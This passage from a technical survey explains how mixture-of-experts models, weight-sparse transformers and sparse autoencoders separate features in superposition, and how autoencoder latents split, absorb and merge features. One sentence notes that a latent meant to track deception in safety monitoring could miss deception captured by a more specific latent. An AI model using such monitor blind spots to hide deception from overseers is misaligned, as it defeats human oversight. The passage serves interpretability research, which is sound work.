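The benefit is large in very narrow networks and almost disappears at 64 neurons. At 32 neurons, a network split into four performed as well as an unsplit one with 1.2 times as many weights. Results on other image datasets followed the same pattern. On the full ImageNet task, with 1,000 categories, a five-layer network with 16 neurons per layer improved only from 46.9% to 47.0%.

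Kong and colleagues conclude from the control that the gain comes from giving the copies separate inputs, not from the added neurons alone. Their results support this for networks of 32 neurons or more, where the control did worse than the unsplit network. In narrower networks, where the gains are largest, the control did almost as well as the full method. A classifier with four neurons must score all 100 categories from four numbers, and extra neurons relieve that bottleneck whether or not they reduce interference.

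Kong and colleagues grouped the inputs by their apparent features, which they estimated from the Gram matrix of the trained weights. This did no better than a random split, and they take this as a sign that the grouping had not found the true features.

They also tested classifiers with up to nine layers and a small convolutional network trained together with its classifier, but left transformers to future work. In the CIFAR-100 tests, the gains shrank less with width when the number of categories grew along with the number of neurons. The benefit might therefore persist in a language model's feedforward layers, which have thousands of neurons, if the features far outnumber the neurons.

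### Experts that run only when needed

Fixed Parameter Expansion saves computation only on hardware that can skip individual zero weights. A mixture-of-experts model skips whole blocks of neurons, which is much easier for ordinary hardware. Each of its feedforward layers consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router. The router scores the experts for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. Many developers already use this design because it makes large models cheaper to run.

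In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the 2022 prediction in toy models. They gave each expert its own small version of the autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* and trained the whole model to reconstruct 100 features. The dense model had 20 dimensions. The mixture-of-experts models divided 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts and used 4 or 5 dimensions on each input.

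The dense model represented the most features per dimension. With more experts, this number fell towards one, the value for a layer without superposition. Total capacity was about the same in all the models, close to the 20 available dimensions. However, the dense model had the lowest loss at every level of sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts.

This comparison held the total number of weights fixed, so the models with experts did less computation per input than the dense model. The prediction, however, is about adding neurons while keeping computation the same. Chaudhari and colleagues approximated this in much smaller models, with two or three features, by adding experts while keeping the number of active dimensions constant. They found that the prediction held in these models, as some experts stored their features with much less overlap than the dense model, and the average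 loss fell as they added experts.

Even so, experts did not reliably give features their own directions. In another test, each model had 100 features and ten experts with ten dimensions each, enough in total for one dimension per feature. Of 1,000 experts trained from ordinary random weights, 461 represented no feature without superposition. Each input could use only the ten dimensions of its chosen expert, which had to reconstruct all of that input's active features.

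Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a way to avoid superposition entirely by using a separate expert for every possible combination of active features. With 100 features and five active at a time, this would take about 75 million experts.

### Neurons in real mixture-of-experts models

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) looked for the same effect in 12 language models. They used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations of only k neurons. If the classifier works well with k = 1, one neuron tracks the concept closely, whereas if it needs dozens of neurons, the concept is spread across them. They tested 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of computer code.

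A single neuron from the best expert often detected a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. The gap shrank as the classifier used more neurons, and it was larger for models that ran a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral-8x7B, which runs a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%.

OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, did better on these tests than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. Both have about 7 billion weights, but OLMoE-1B-7B uses only about 1 billion per token, while OLMo-7B uses all of them. This comparison addresses the objection that mixture-of-experts models simply have more weights.

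However, the method favours mixture-of-experts models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best result, whereas a dense model has only one feedforward block per layer to search. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the examples. They began with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but this filtering can upset the balance, and their accuracy measure, the F1 score, rises with the share of positives. A classifier that labels every example positive scores 0.67 when half of the examples are positive and 0.95 when 90% are.

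A good single-neuron detector is also not necessarily monosemantic. The neuron might respond to other concepts that the test examples did not include.

Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts instead of neurons. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert, based on the texts where the expert had the most effect, and another model used the label to predict where the expert would be active. Most labels scored above 0.8 on this test. One expert in OLMoE, for example, promotes closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Such a label helps an analyst find the relevant part of a model, but an expert contains many neurons, so the label isn't a list of features.

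The toy and language-model results are both in the direction predicted in 2022, but they don't show that routing removes superposition from a language model. None of these studies measured the overlap between feature directions in a real model, and Herbst and colleagues expect some superposition to remain inside experts and possibly between them. All the experts also read from and write to the same residual stream, where features can overlap even if each expert's neurons respond cleanly.

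### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended to transformers the idea of spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons. They trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually lowered the share of nonzero weights over the first half of training. A zeroed weight could return if a later step made it large enough. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations in most parts of the network.

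With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, or channels, of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up more of the limited number of nonzero weights. Sparse weights also give the channels a meaning they lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating the stream would turn a few nonzero weights into many.

To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and channels, that could do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar training loss.

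The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, then copies the type of mark to the end of the string.

### How far to trust the small circuits

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks and a weaker advantage on the third. But the search for small circuits could find ones that did not reflect what the model was doing. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit of about 30 components that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 components for the real task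 of choosing "he" or "she".

Drori also searched for circuits using sentences about two people of opposite genders, then tested them on sentences about two people of the same gender. On the same-gender sentences, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, so they had captured a shortcut that the model did not rely on. Drori's criticism concerns the search, not sparse training, but it makes the size of a circuit weak evidence about how well separated a model's features are.

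Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule succeeded if it covered at most half of the text, restoring the weight there recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only in the rest of the text recovered at most 25%.

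On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights reliably passed in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, and 9.6% did in one trained by Drori. Only 1.5% did in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, another dense model. Sparse training therefore makes individual weights easier to explain, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had no reliable short explanation.

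### What sparse weights cost

Gao and colleagues found that making the weights sparser at a fixed total size produced smaller circuits but raised the loss. Adding width while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. This result is similar to that of Kong and colleagues, but in transformers. Gao and colleagues could not scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability.

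Computation is the larger obstacle. Sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights can't use those units efficiently. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block units perform about 989 trillion operations per second and everything else about 60 trillion. Sparse models therefore use fewer nonzero weights but not less computation, which is the real limit according to the 2022 argument. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

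Some superposition also seems to remain. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other work, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a small amount of superposition may be efficient, or that their models, which have thousands of channels, would need to be far wider to avoid it.

They also propose combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts layers. Because each token would use only some of the experts, they hope the model could have more nonzero weights in total without falling back into superposition.

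## How an overcomplete sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) puts the extra neurons in a second network and leaves the studied model unchanged. The second network learns to reconstruct one layer's activations by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature direction. Because the SAE runs only when someone analyses the model, its width adds no computation to ordinary use.

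### From activations to directions

Researchers first choose a site in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. They run the model on a large body of text and record the activation vector h at each token. The encoder turns h into n latent values, where n is usually much larger than the layer's width m:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from the latents:

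ĥ = b_dec + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_nD_n

Here D_i is column i of the decoder matrix W_dec, and b_dec is the part that all activations share. Apart from b_dec, the sum has the same form as h = Σ f_i w_i. If training succeeds, the columns D_i approximate the feature directions w_i, and the latent values z_i approximate the feature values f_i.

In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training minimizes

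L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the latents' activations and is weighted by λ. The decoder columns must keep a length of 1. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training could otherwise shrink the latents and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the latents any sparser.

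One good solution for the pentagon reuses the toy model's scaling and bias. Latent i gets encoder weights 1.45w_i, a bias of −0.45 and decoder column w_i. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, then only latent 1 fires, and the decoder returns exactly w₁.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same weights in the encoder and the decoder, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should resemble the one that defines it. Sharing the weights halves the memory the SAE needs. It did not reduce performance on the residual stream but sometimes did on feedforward layers.

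Letting a feature's encoder weights differ from its decoder column can reduce interference from other features. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.71, 0.71). Reading "cat" along its own direction also picks up 0.71 of any "happy" present, but reading it along (1, −1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) explain in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that a readout vector should be nearly perpendicular to the other features' directions, whatever its angle to its own feature's direction. This is why researchers use the decoder column to estimate a feature's direction and treat the encoder weights as a detector.

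### Four ways to keep most latents silent

Current SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The table compares four sparsity rules on two inputs, assuming four latents with perpendicular directions. The header lists the strength of each direction in each input.

| Rule | Input A: 5, 1, 0.5, 0.2 | Input B: 4, 3, 2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 2 | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0.5 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 0, 0 |
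| BatchTopK, average of 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 0 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1.2 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1.5 |

With an L1 penalty, a direction of strength a whose latent has value z contributes (a − z)² + λz to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero when a is below λ/2, so the penalty sets weak latents to zero and lowers the rest. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found this shrinkage in trained SAEs, and it grew worse as λ increased. Scaling the values back up afterwards does not fully fix the problem, because the penalty can also distort the directions.

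The Gated SAE uses one set of encoder outputs to determine which latents fire and another to set their strengths, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first set. It needed about half as many active latents as a standard SAE for a similar reconstruction, but each training step took 50% more computation. Raters who did not know which SAE a latent came from found latents from the two about equally easy to interpret.

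**TopK.** Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents on each input. This lets the researcher set L0, the average number of active latents, directly, and no penalty shrinks the latents' values. At equal sparsity, these SAEs reconstructed activations better than SAEs with an L1 penalty. But every input gets the same number of latents, regardless of its complexity. In the table, TopK keeps a reading of 1 on input A, which may be interference, and discards a reading of 2 on input B.

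**BatchTopK.** *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) selects latents across a whole batch of inputs. It keeps the largest values in the batch, an average of k per input, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one. During training, however, the latents that fire on one input depend on which other inputs are in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch selection, equal to the average of the smallest value kept in each batch. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives the rule's statistical assumptions. One is that the latent values of different inputs are independent, which is unlikely for neighbouring tokens in a text.

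*Jumping Ahead* (2024) uses the JumpReLU activation, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and the rest pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, so it causes no shrinkage. But the count stays constant as a threshold moves and then jumps, so it has no useful slope for training. Training therefore uses an artificial slope within a narrow band around each threshold, and only inputs that fall inside this band can move the threshold. The researcher also has to find, by trial and error, the penalty weight λ that gives the desired number of active latents (L0).

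### Why reconstruction is not enough

An SAE with 2m latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly without learning anything about features, by using one latent for the positive values of each neuron and another for the negative values. More generally, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that multiplying the matrix of directions by any invertible matrix, and the feature values by its inverse, gives the same activations.

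The sparsity penalty favors a dictionary that contains the feature directions over others that reconstruct the activations equally well. Suppose one feature is active at strength 1, so that h equals its direction w_i. A dictionary that contains w_i can reconstruct h with one latent at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 1. By the triangle inequality, reconstructing h from other unit-length directions requires strengths that sum to more than 1. For example, reconstructing the pentagon vector w₂ = (0.31, 0.95) from the two neuron axes gives a penalty of 0.31 + 0.95 = 1.26.

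This argument depends on features occurring separately. If two perpendicular features always occur together at strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 with separate latents but 1.41 with a single latent for the combination. The penalty therefore favours the single latent, whose direction matches neither feature.

Sparsity also stops being informative when taken to an extreme. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every input with one active latent by placing directions everywhere in the space. The method works only if the SAE has to reconstruct many different inputs from a limited dictionary.

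### When a sparse code is unique

Compressed sensing gives precise guarantees for the easier problem where the directions are already known. If two different codes, each with at most k active features, produce the same h, then subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k directions that cancels to zero. The code is therefore unique if the dictionary has no such combination. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) states this condition as k < spark/2, where the spark is the smallest number of directions that can cancel.

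The spark is usually too hard to compute, but the largest overlap μ between any two directions gives a bound on it. Suppose several unit-length directions cancel, and consider the one with the largest coefficient. Each of the others can offset at most a fraction μ of it, so there must be at least 1/μ others. It follows that the code is unique if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

At μ = 0.1, a cancellation needs at least 11 directions. Two codes with five active features each involve at most ten between them, so the guarantee covers five active features but not six. In the pentagon, μ is 0.81 and the limit is 1.1 active features, so the guarantee covers only one. This agrees with the earlier collision, in which features 1 and 3 together looked like feature 2.

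Finding the code by brute force is impractical because 1,000 features with five active allow more than eight trillion combinations. *Double-Layer Compressive Sensing Based Efficient DOA Estimation in WSAN*, which applies the theory to locating signal sources with a sensor network, gives the same limit on k and notes that a much easier calculation finds the same answer. This calculation selects the code with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that produce h exactly. The L1 penalty in an SAE is a softened version of this rule.

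The guarantee is conservative because μ cannot fall below about 1/√m when features far outnumber dimensions. A layer with 4,096 dimensions therefore gets a guarantee for at most 32 active features. One pair of related features with an overlap of 0.5 reduces that limit to one, even if the pair is rarely active. Restricted isometry, a condition on whole groups of directions, permits many more active features. It requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code when turning it into an activation vector. Random directions very probably satisfy this condition once m reaches the order of k log(d/k), where d is the number of features.

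### Linear readout and sparse optimization

A linear readout computes one dot product per feature. When k features are active, the interference in each dot product can reach about kμ. Keeping it below a tolerance ε requires μ to be below ε/k, and since μ is at least about 1/√m, the width m must be at least on the order of k²/ε². Choosing readout vectors that differ from the feature directions helps little. Garg and colleagues prove that any linear readout that works for every combination of k features needs a width at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(d/k), and that a width on the order of k² log d is enough.

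Sparse optimization needs a width that grows nearly linearly with k, the number of features active at once. For a million features with 100 active at once, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that sparse optimization needs about 920 dimensions and a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical residual stream of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. Both estimates come from setting the unknown constant factors in the formulas to 1, so they are more useful for comparing how the two requirements grow than for predicting the width a particular model needs.

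The advantage comes from correcting for interference. A standard algorithm, ISTA, starts with every feature value at zero and then repeats three steps:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from h.
2. Compare what remains with each direction and adjust the feature values accordingly.
3. Reduce all values slightly, setting the smallest to zero.

Once the algorithm has accounted for a strong feature, little of it is left in the remainder to interfere with the readings of the others, whereas a linear readout doesn't make this correction.

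An SAE's encoder is much closer to the linear readout, since it takes one set of dot products and applies a threshold. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout does not greatly increase the number of features it can handle. But their bounds cover the worst combinations of features. If most combinations are harmless, a threshold can still help a lot on average, as the ReLU did in the toy models.

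### Learning the dictionary itself

Compressed sensing assumes that the directions are known, which *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls unrealistic for neural networks. An SAE has to learn the directions from the activations alone, which is possible only if the activations determine a single dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that sparsity determines the dictionary under two conditions. Suppose the true dictionary describes every input exactly with at most K active features. It must keep different sparse codes well apart, as in restricted isometry, and the inputs must include every combination of K features at sufficiently varied strengths. Any other dictionary of the same size and sparsity then contains the same features in a different order. No dictionary of any size can describe every input with fewer than K latents,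 and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K for some inputs. These results cover only competing dictionaries that also meet the separation condition, which excludes a dictionary with directions everywhere.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree without a sidewalk. That would take "sidewalktree" and a second invented word, "nosidewalk", so the words "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient.

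With a million features and 100 active at a time, the requirement to include every combination means covering about 10⁴⁴² of them, far more than any collection of text could contain. Many may be impossible in any text, such as those that include a feature for dogs but not one for animals.

Real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove the weaker result that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common features if its sparsity is right, its reconstruction error is near the minimum, and each feature sometimes appears without the others. A modified version allows for hierarchies such as dogs and animals.

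They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which convert texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features found by SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. When the SAEs were trained on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the match rate was mostly 0% and never more than 15%.

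These matches suggest that SAEs find something stable in the activations, but they do not prove that the shared directions are the model's own features, because two SAEs could make the same mistake. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge earlier findings that SAEs differing only in their random starting weights learn partly different features.

Even if a unique dictionary exists in principle, training may not find it. Cui and colleagues (2025), as reviewed by Shi and colleagues, solved for the best possible SAE in certain cases and found that it recovers the true features only when they are extremely sparse. Tang and colleagues (2026) show that the training objective can leave the features undetermined.

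### What the one-step encoder gives up

Sparse coding, the older method, solves an optimization problem for each input, while an SAE computes the code in a single pass through its encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes the SAE as an approximation to sparse coding. The approximation is exact only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return the best code for every activation.

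*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder cannot produce every possible sparse code once two or more features can be active together. Before the activation function, all n latent readings are linear functions of the same m numbers, so they can vary in only m independent ways. The activation function acts on each reading separately, which is not enough to produce the remaining codes.

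In a small simulation with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features, sparse coding recovered the feature values over 10% better than an SAE. The gap widened in a larger test with 1,000 features. O'Neill and colleagues then trained dictionaries of 16,896 latents on GPT-2 and had a language model explain the latents and predict where they fire. Adding a hidden layer to the SAE's encoder raised the median score for these predictions from about 0.6 to 0.83. Sparse coding scored no better than the ordinary SAE, although they had not tuned it well. The gain may therefore come mostly from some effect of the larger encoder other than solving the optimization problem more accurately.

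Bricken and colleagues chose the simple encoder because it scales easily to billions of activations and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot use. A feedforward layer also first applies one matrix and one activation function to its input, so an SAE has roughly the same power as the model's next step. O'Neill and colleagues consider this too restrictive, because many rounds of computation produce the activations. Which features the model can use is an empirical question that neither argument settles.

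Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether an SAE's encoder or its dictionary of learned directions was the bigger problem. Keeping the dictionary but replacing the encoder with FISTA, a faster version of ISTA, barely improved recovery of the known features. When they gave FISTA the true directions instead, it recovered the features almost perfectly, even in combinations missing from the training data, so the main obstacle was the SAE's dictionary.

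The encoder may still be part of the problem, since an SAE learns its directions through the codes its encoder produces. In the small simulation by O'Neill and colleagues, sparse coding and larger encoders also learned directions about 10% closer to the true ones. But better optimization does not always recover the true directions. With 5,000 features, the dictionary that Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned with FISTA had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with them.

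### From thousands of latents to millions

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 dimensions. For their main interpretability comparison, they used only twice as many latents as dimensions. The same year, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer. The dictionaries ranged from 1 to 256 times the size of the layer, and the team studied one with 4,096 latents in detail.

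By 2024, Gao and colleagues had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. Anthropic trained one with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet activations, but only about 12 million of those latents fired at all on a large sample of text.

A latent that stops firing also stops receiving a training signal, like the silent neurons in the wide toy networks. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues started with matching encoder and decoder directions and added a loss that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of latents died without such measures, compared with 7% in the largest SAE trained with them.

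Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offers more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs, which cover every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third. According to Shi and colleagues, training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The latents overlap, according to the release, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK remain common in 2026. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all its SAEs on language models, and *VFUSE* (2026) uses it to study features of dangerous proteins. Matryoshka SAEs combine BatchTopK with nested dictionaries to reduce absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Transcoders also use sparse latents, but they learn to predict a feedforward layer's output from its input, so they approximate the layer's computation instead of a single set of activations.

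Larger dictionaries need many more weights and much more computation to train. An SAE with n latents on a stream of m dimensions has about 2mn weights, so 16 million latents on a stream of 4,096 dimensions would need 131 billion. Gao and colleagues found that, on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as n to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of latents therefore takes about 1.6 times as many tokens and, because each token takes twice the work, about three times the computation. They expect this trend to break eventually, because each latent would receive a training signal from ever fewer tokens. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error.

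### The part that stays unexplained

Even very large SAEs do not reproduce the activations completely. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the reported reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Shi and colleagues also give a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share with n latents is

0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. No number of latents would bring it below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs tested.

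The part of the activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's performance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions from their largest SAE, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the computation. The same SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance on a more common scale, where 0% means replacing the activations with zeros and 100% means leaving them intact. This scale makes the SAE look almost perfect because replacing a whole layer's activations with zeros does so much damage that almost any reasonable reconstruction scores well in comparison.

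Some of the error comes from the SAE itself, through shrinkage, dead latents, or features too rare to get a latent. Some may come from activations that are not sparse sums of directions. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of the activations could be unstructured noise. In a control with random data, adding latents reduced the error much more slowly than on GPT-2.

But noise can't fully explain the error. Engels and colleagues could predict much of its size, and some of its direction, from the original activation with a simple linear formula. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same passages of text as smaller ones.

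## How dictionary size and sparsity distort the learned features

A larger dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately, partly because it contains features of the model that a smaller dictionary lacks. The rest of the improvement comes from rearranging features that the smaller dictionary already had, often into latents that match the true features less well. This happens because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and the true features are not always the best way to achieve that.

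Researchers have described four such distortions:

| Distortion | True features | Learned latents | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | punctuation mark | comma; period; question mark | wide dictionaries |
| Absorption | animal; dog | animal except dog; dog and animal | wide dictionaries |
| Composition | red; square | red square | wide dictionaries |
| Hedging | animal; dog | animal with some dog mixed in | narrow dictionaries |

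### One feature, several latents

Bricken and colleagues noticed splitting in 2023. A small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports an SAE with one latent for tokens that begin with a capital "L" and another for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l".

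Such splits are easy to spot and can be useful, but the general concept may have no latent of its own. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of a dictionary with latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general. The direction for punctuation is then present only as a shared part of the narrower latents' directions, even if the model uses the general concept.

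Splitting does not necessarily mean that the model has finer features for a larger dictionary to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on data from two bell-shaped clusters in 100 dimensions, with no finer features to find. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also studied how GPT-2 handles sentences with two names. At least ten latents together represented a single two-way distinction about position, and each fired on a small set of prompts with no evident theme.

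### A general latent with gaps

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent remains but stops firing on some inputs that contain its feature. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a and d of length 1, and both features fire at strength 1. Animals appear in 25% of inputs and dogs in 5%, and every dog is an animal. The activation vector is then a on 20% of inputs and a + d on 5%.

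A dictionary with the true features needs two active latents for a dog. Another dictionary needs only one:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder column | Value on a | Value on a + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal except dog | a − d | a | 1 | 0 |
| Dog and animal | d | a + d | 0 | 1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly. The true features use 0.30 active latents per input on average, and the alternative uses 0.25.

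Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty falls steadily along the path between the two. If the first encoder is a − δd and the second decoder column is d + δa, the penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the probability of a dog and p₁₀ that of any other animal. As δ goes from 0 to 1, the penalty goes from 0.30 to 0.25 and the reconstruction stays perfect. With decoder columns of length 1, the second latent must fire at 1.41 instead of 1, for a penalty of 0.27, which is still lower than with the true features.

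As Shi and colleagues note, this proof covers one family of solutions and does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. But training did produce absorption in toy models. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features, the first active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When the second could fire only together with the first, the SAE absorbed the first into the second's latent and still recovered the other two. Superposition can't have been the cause, because the features were perpendicular.

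The gaps can also be partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent fired at only 0.22 on inputs where both features had strength 1, and did not fire when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75. Some absorption remained even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty but limits the number of active latents, so absorption frees one to reconstruct something else.

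Absorption depends on the encoder and decoder differing, as with the first latent in the table, which detects a − d but writes a. Tying the two, so that they share the same weights, removed absorption in toy models with four perpendicular features and with ten features in nine dimensions, although reconstruction was no longer perfect in the second case. These tests did not include a language model. Tied weights also prevent a latent from avoiding interference by reading along a different direction from the one it writes.

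### First letters in a language model

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a property they could check for every token, its first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that takes the whole activation vector as input. They then found the latent in each Gemma Scope SAE that best matched each probe. No SAE's latents detected letters as well as the probes did.

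One latent seemed to detect tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply weakened the model's preference for the answer "S". When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model had therefore been getting the first letter from the part of the latent that pointed in that direction.

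Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. According to Shi and colleagues, the average rate reached about 35% of the tokens that the probes classified correctly. That figure comes from a single task and depends on hand-set thresholds. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to another token. The method probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates.

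Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, but those texts don't show where it fails to fire. In safety monitoring, a latent that appears to track deception could therefore miss the kinds of deception that have a more specific latent.

### One latent for a combination

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but a wide dictionary can also merge unrelated features, which is called composition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square, but if it has nine latents, one for each combination, it needs only one. Merging also lowers the L1 penalty, as it does for two features that always occur together.

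Here, however, the saving requires only enough latents, even if colour and shape are uncorrelated. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and shape has its own, but 100 if each colour-shape pair does, so a narrow dictionary has less room for combined latents.

Whether the combinations are mistakes depends on the data. If every input has exactly one colour and one shape, it may be impossible to tell from the activations alone that the network represents colour and shape separately. Separate latents would be more useful if some inputs had a colour but no shape, like the tree without a sidewalk in the "sidewalktree" example.

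### Too few latents for the features

A narrower dictionary is less prone to these distortions, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together.

Take the same animals and dogs, but with a single latent. It would ideally represent "animal" and ignore "dog". Suppose that the encoder and decoder share one direction of length 1, with no biases, and that this direction is tilted from a towards d by an angle θ. The average squared error is then

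0.20 sin²θ + 0.05(1 − sin 2θ)

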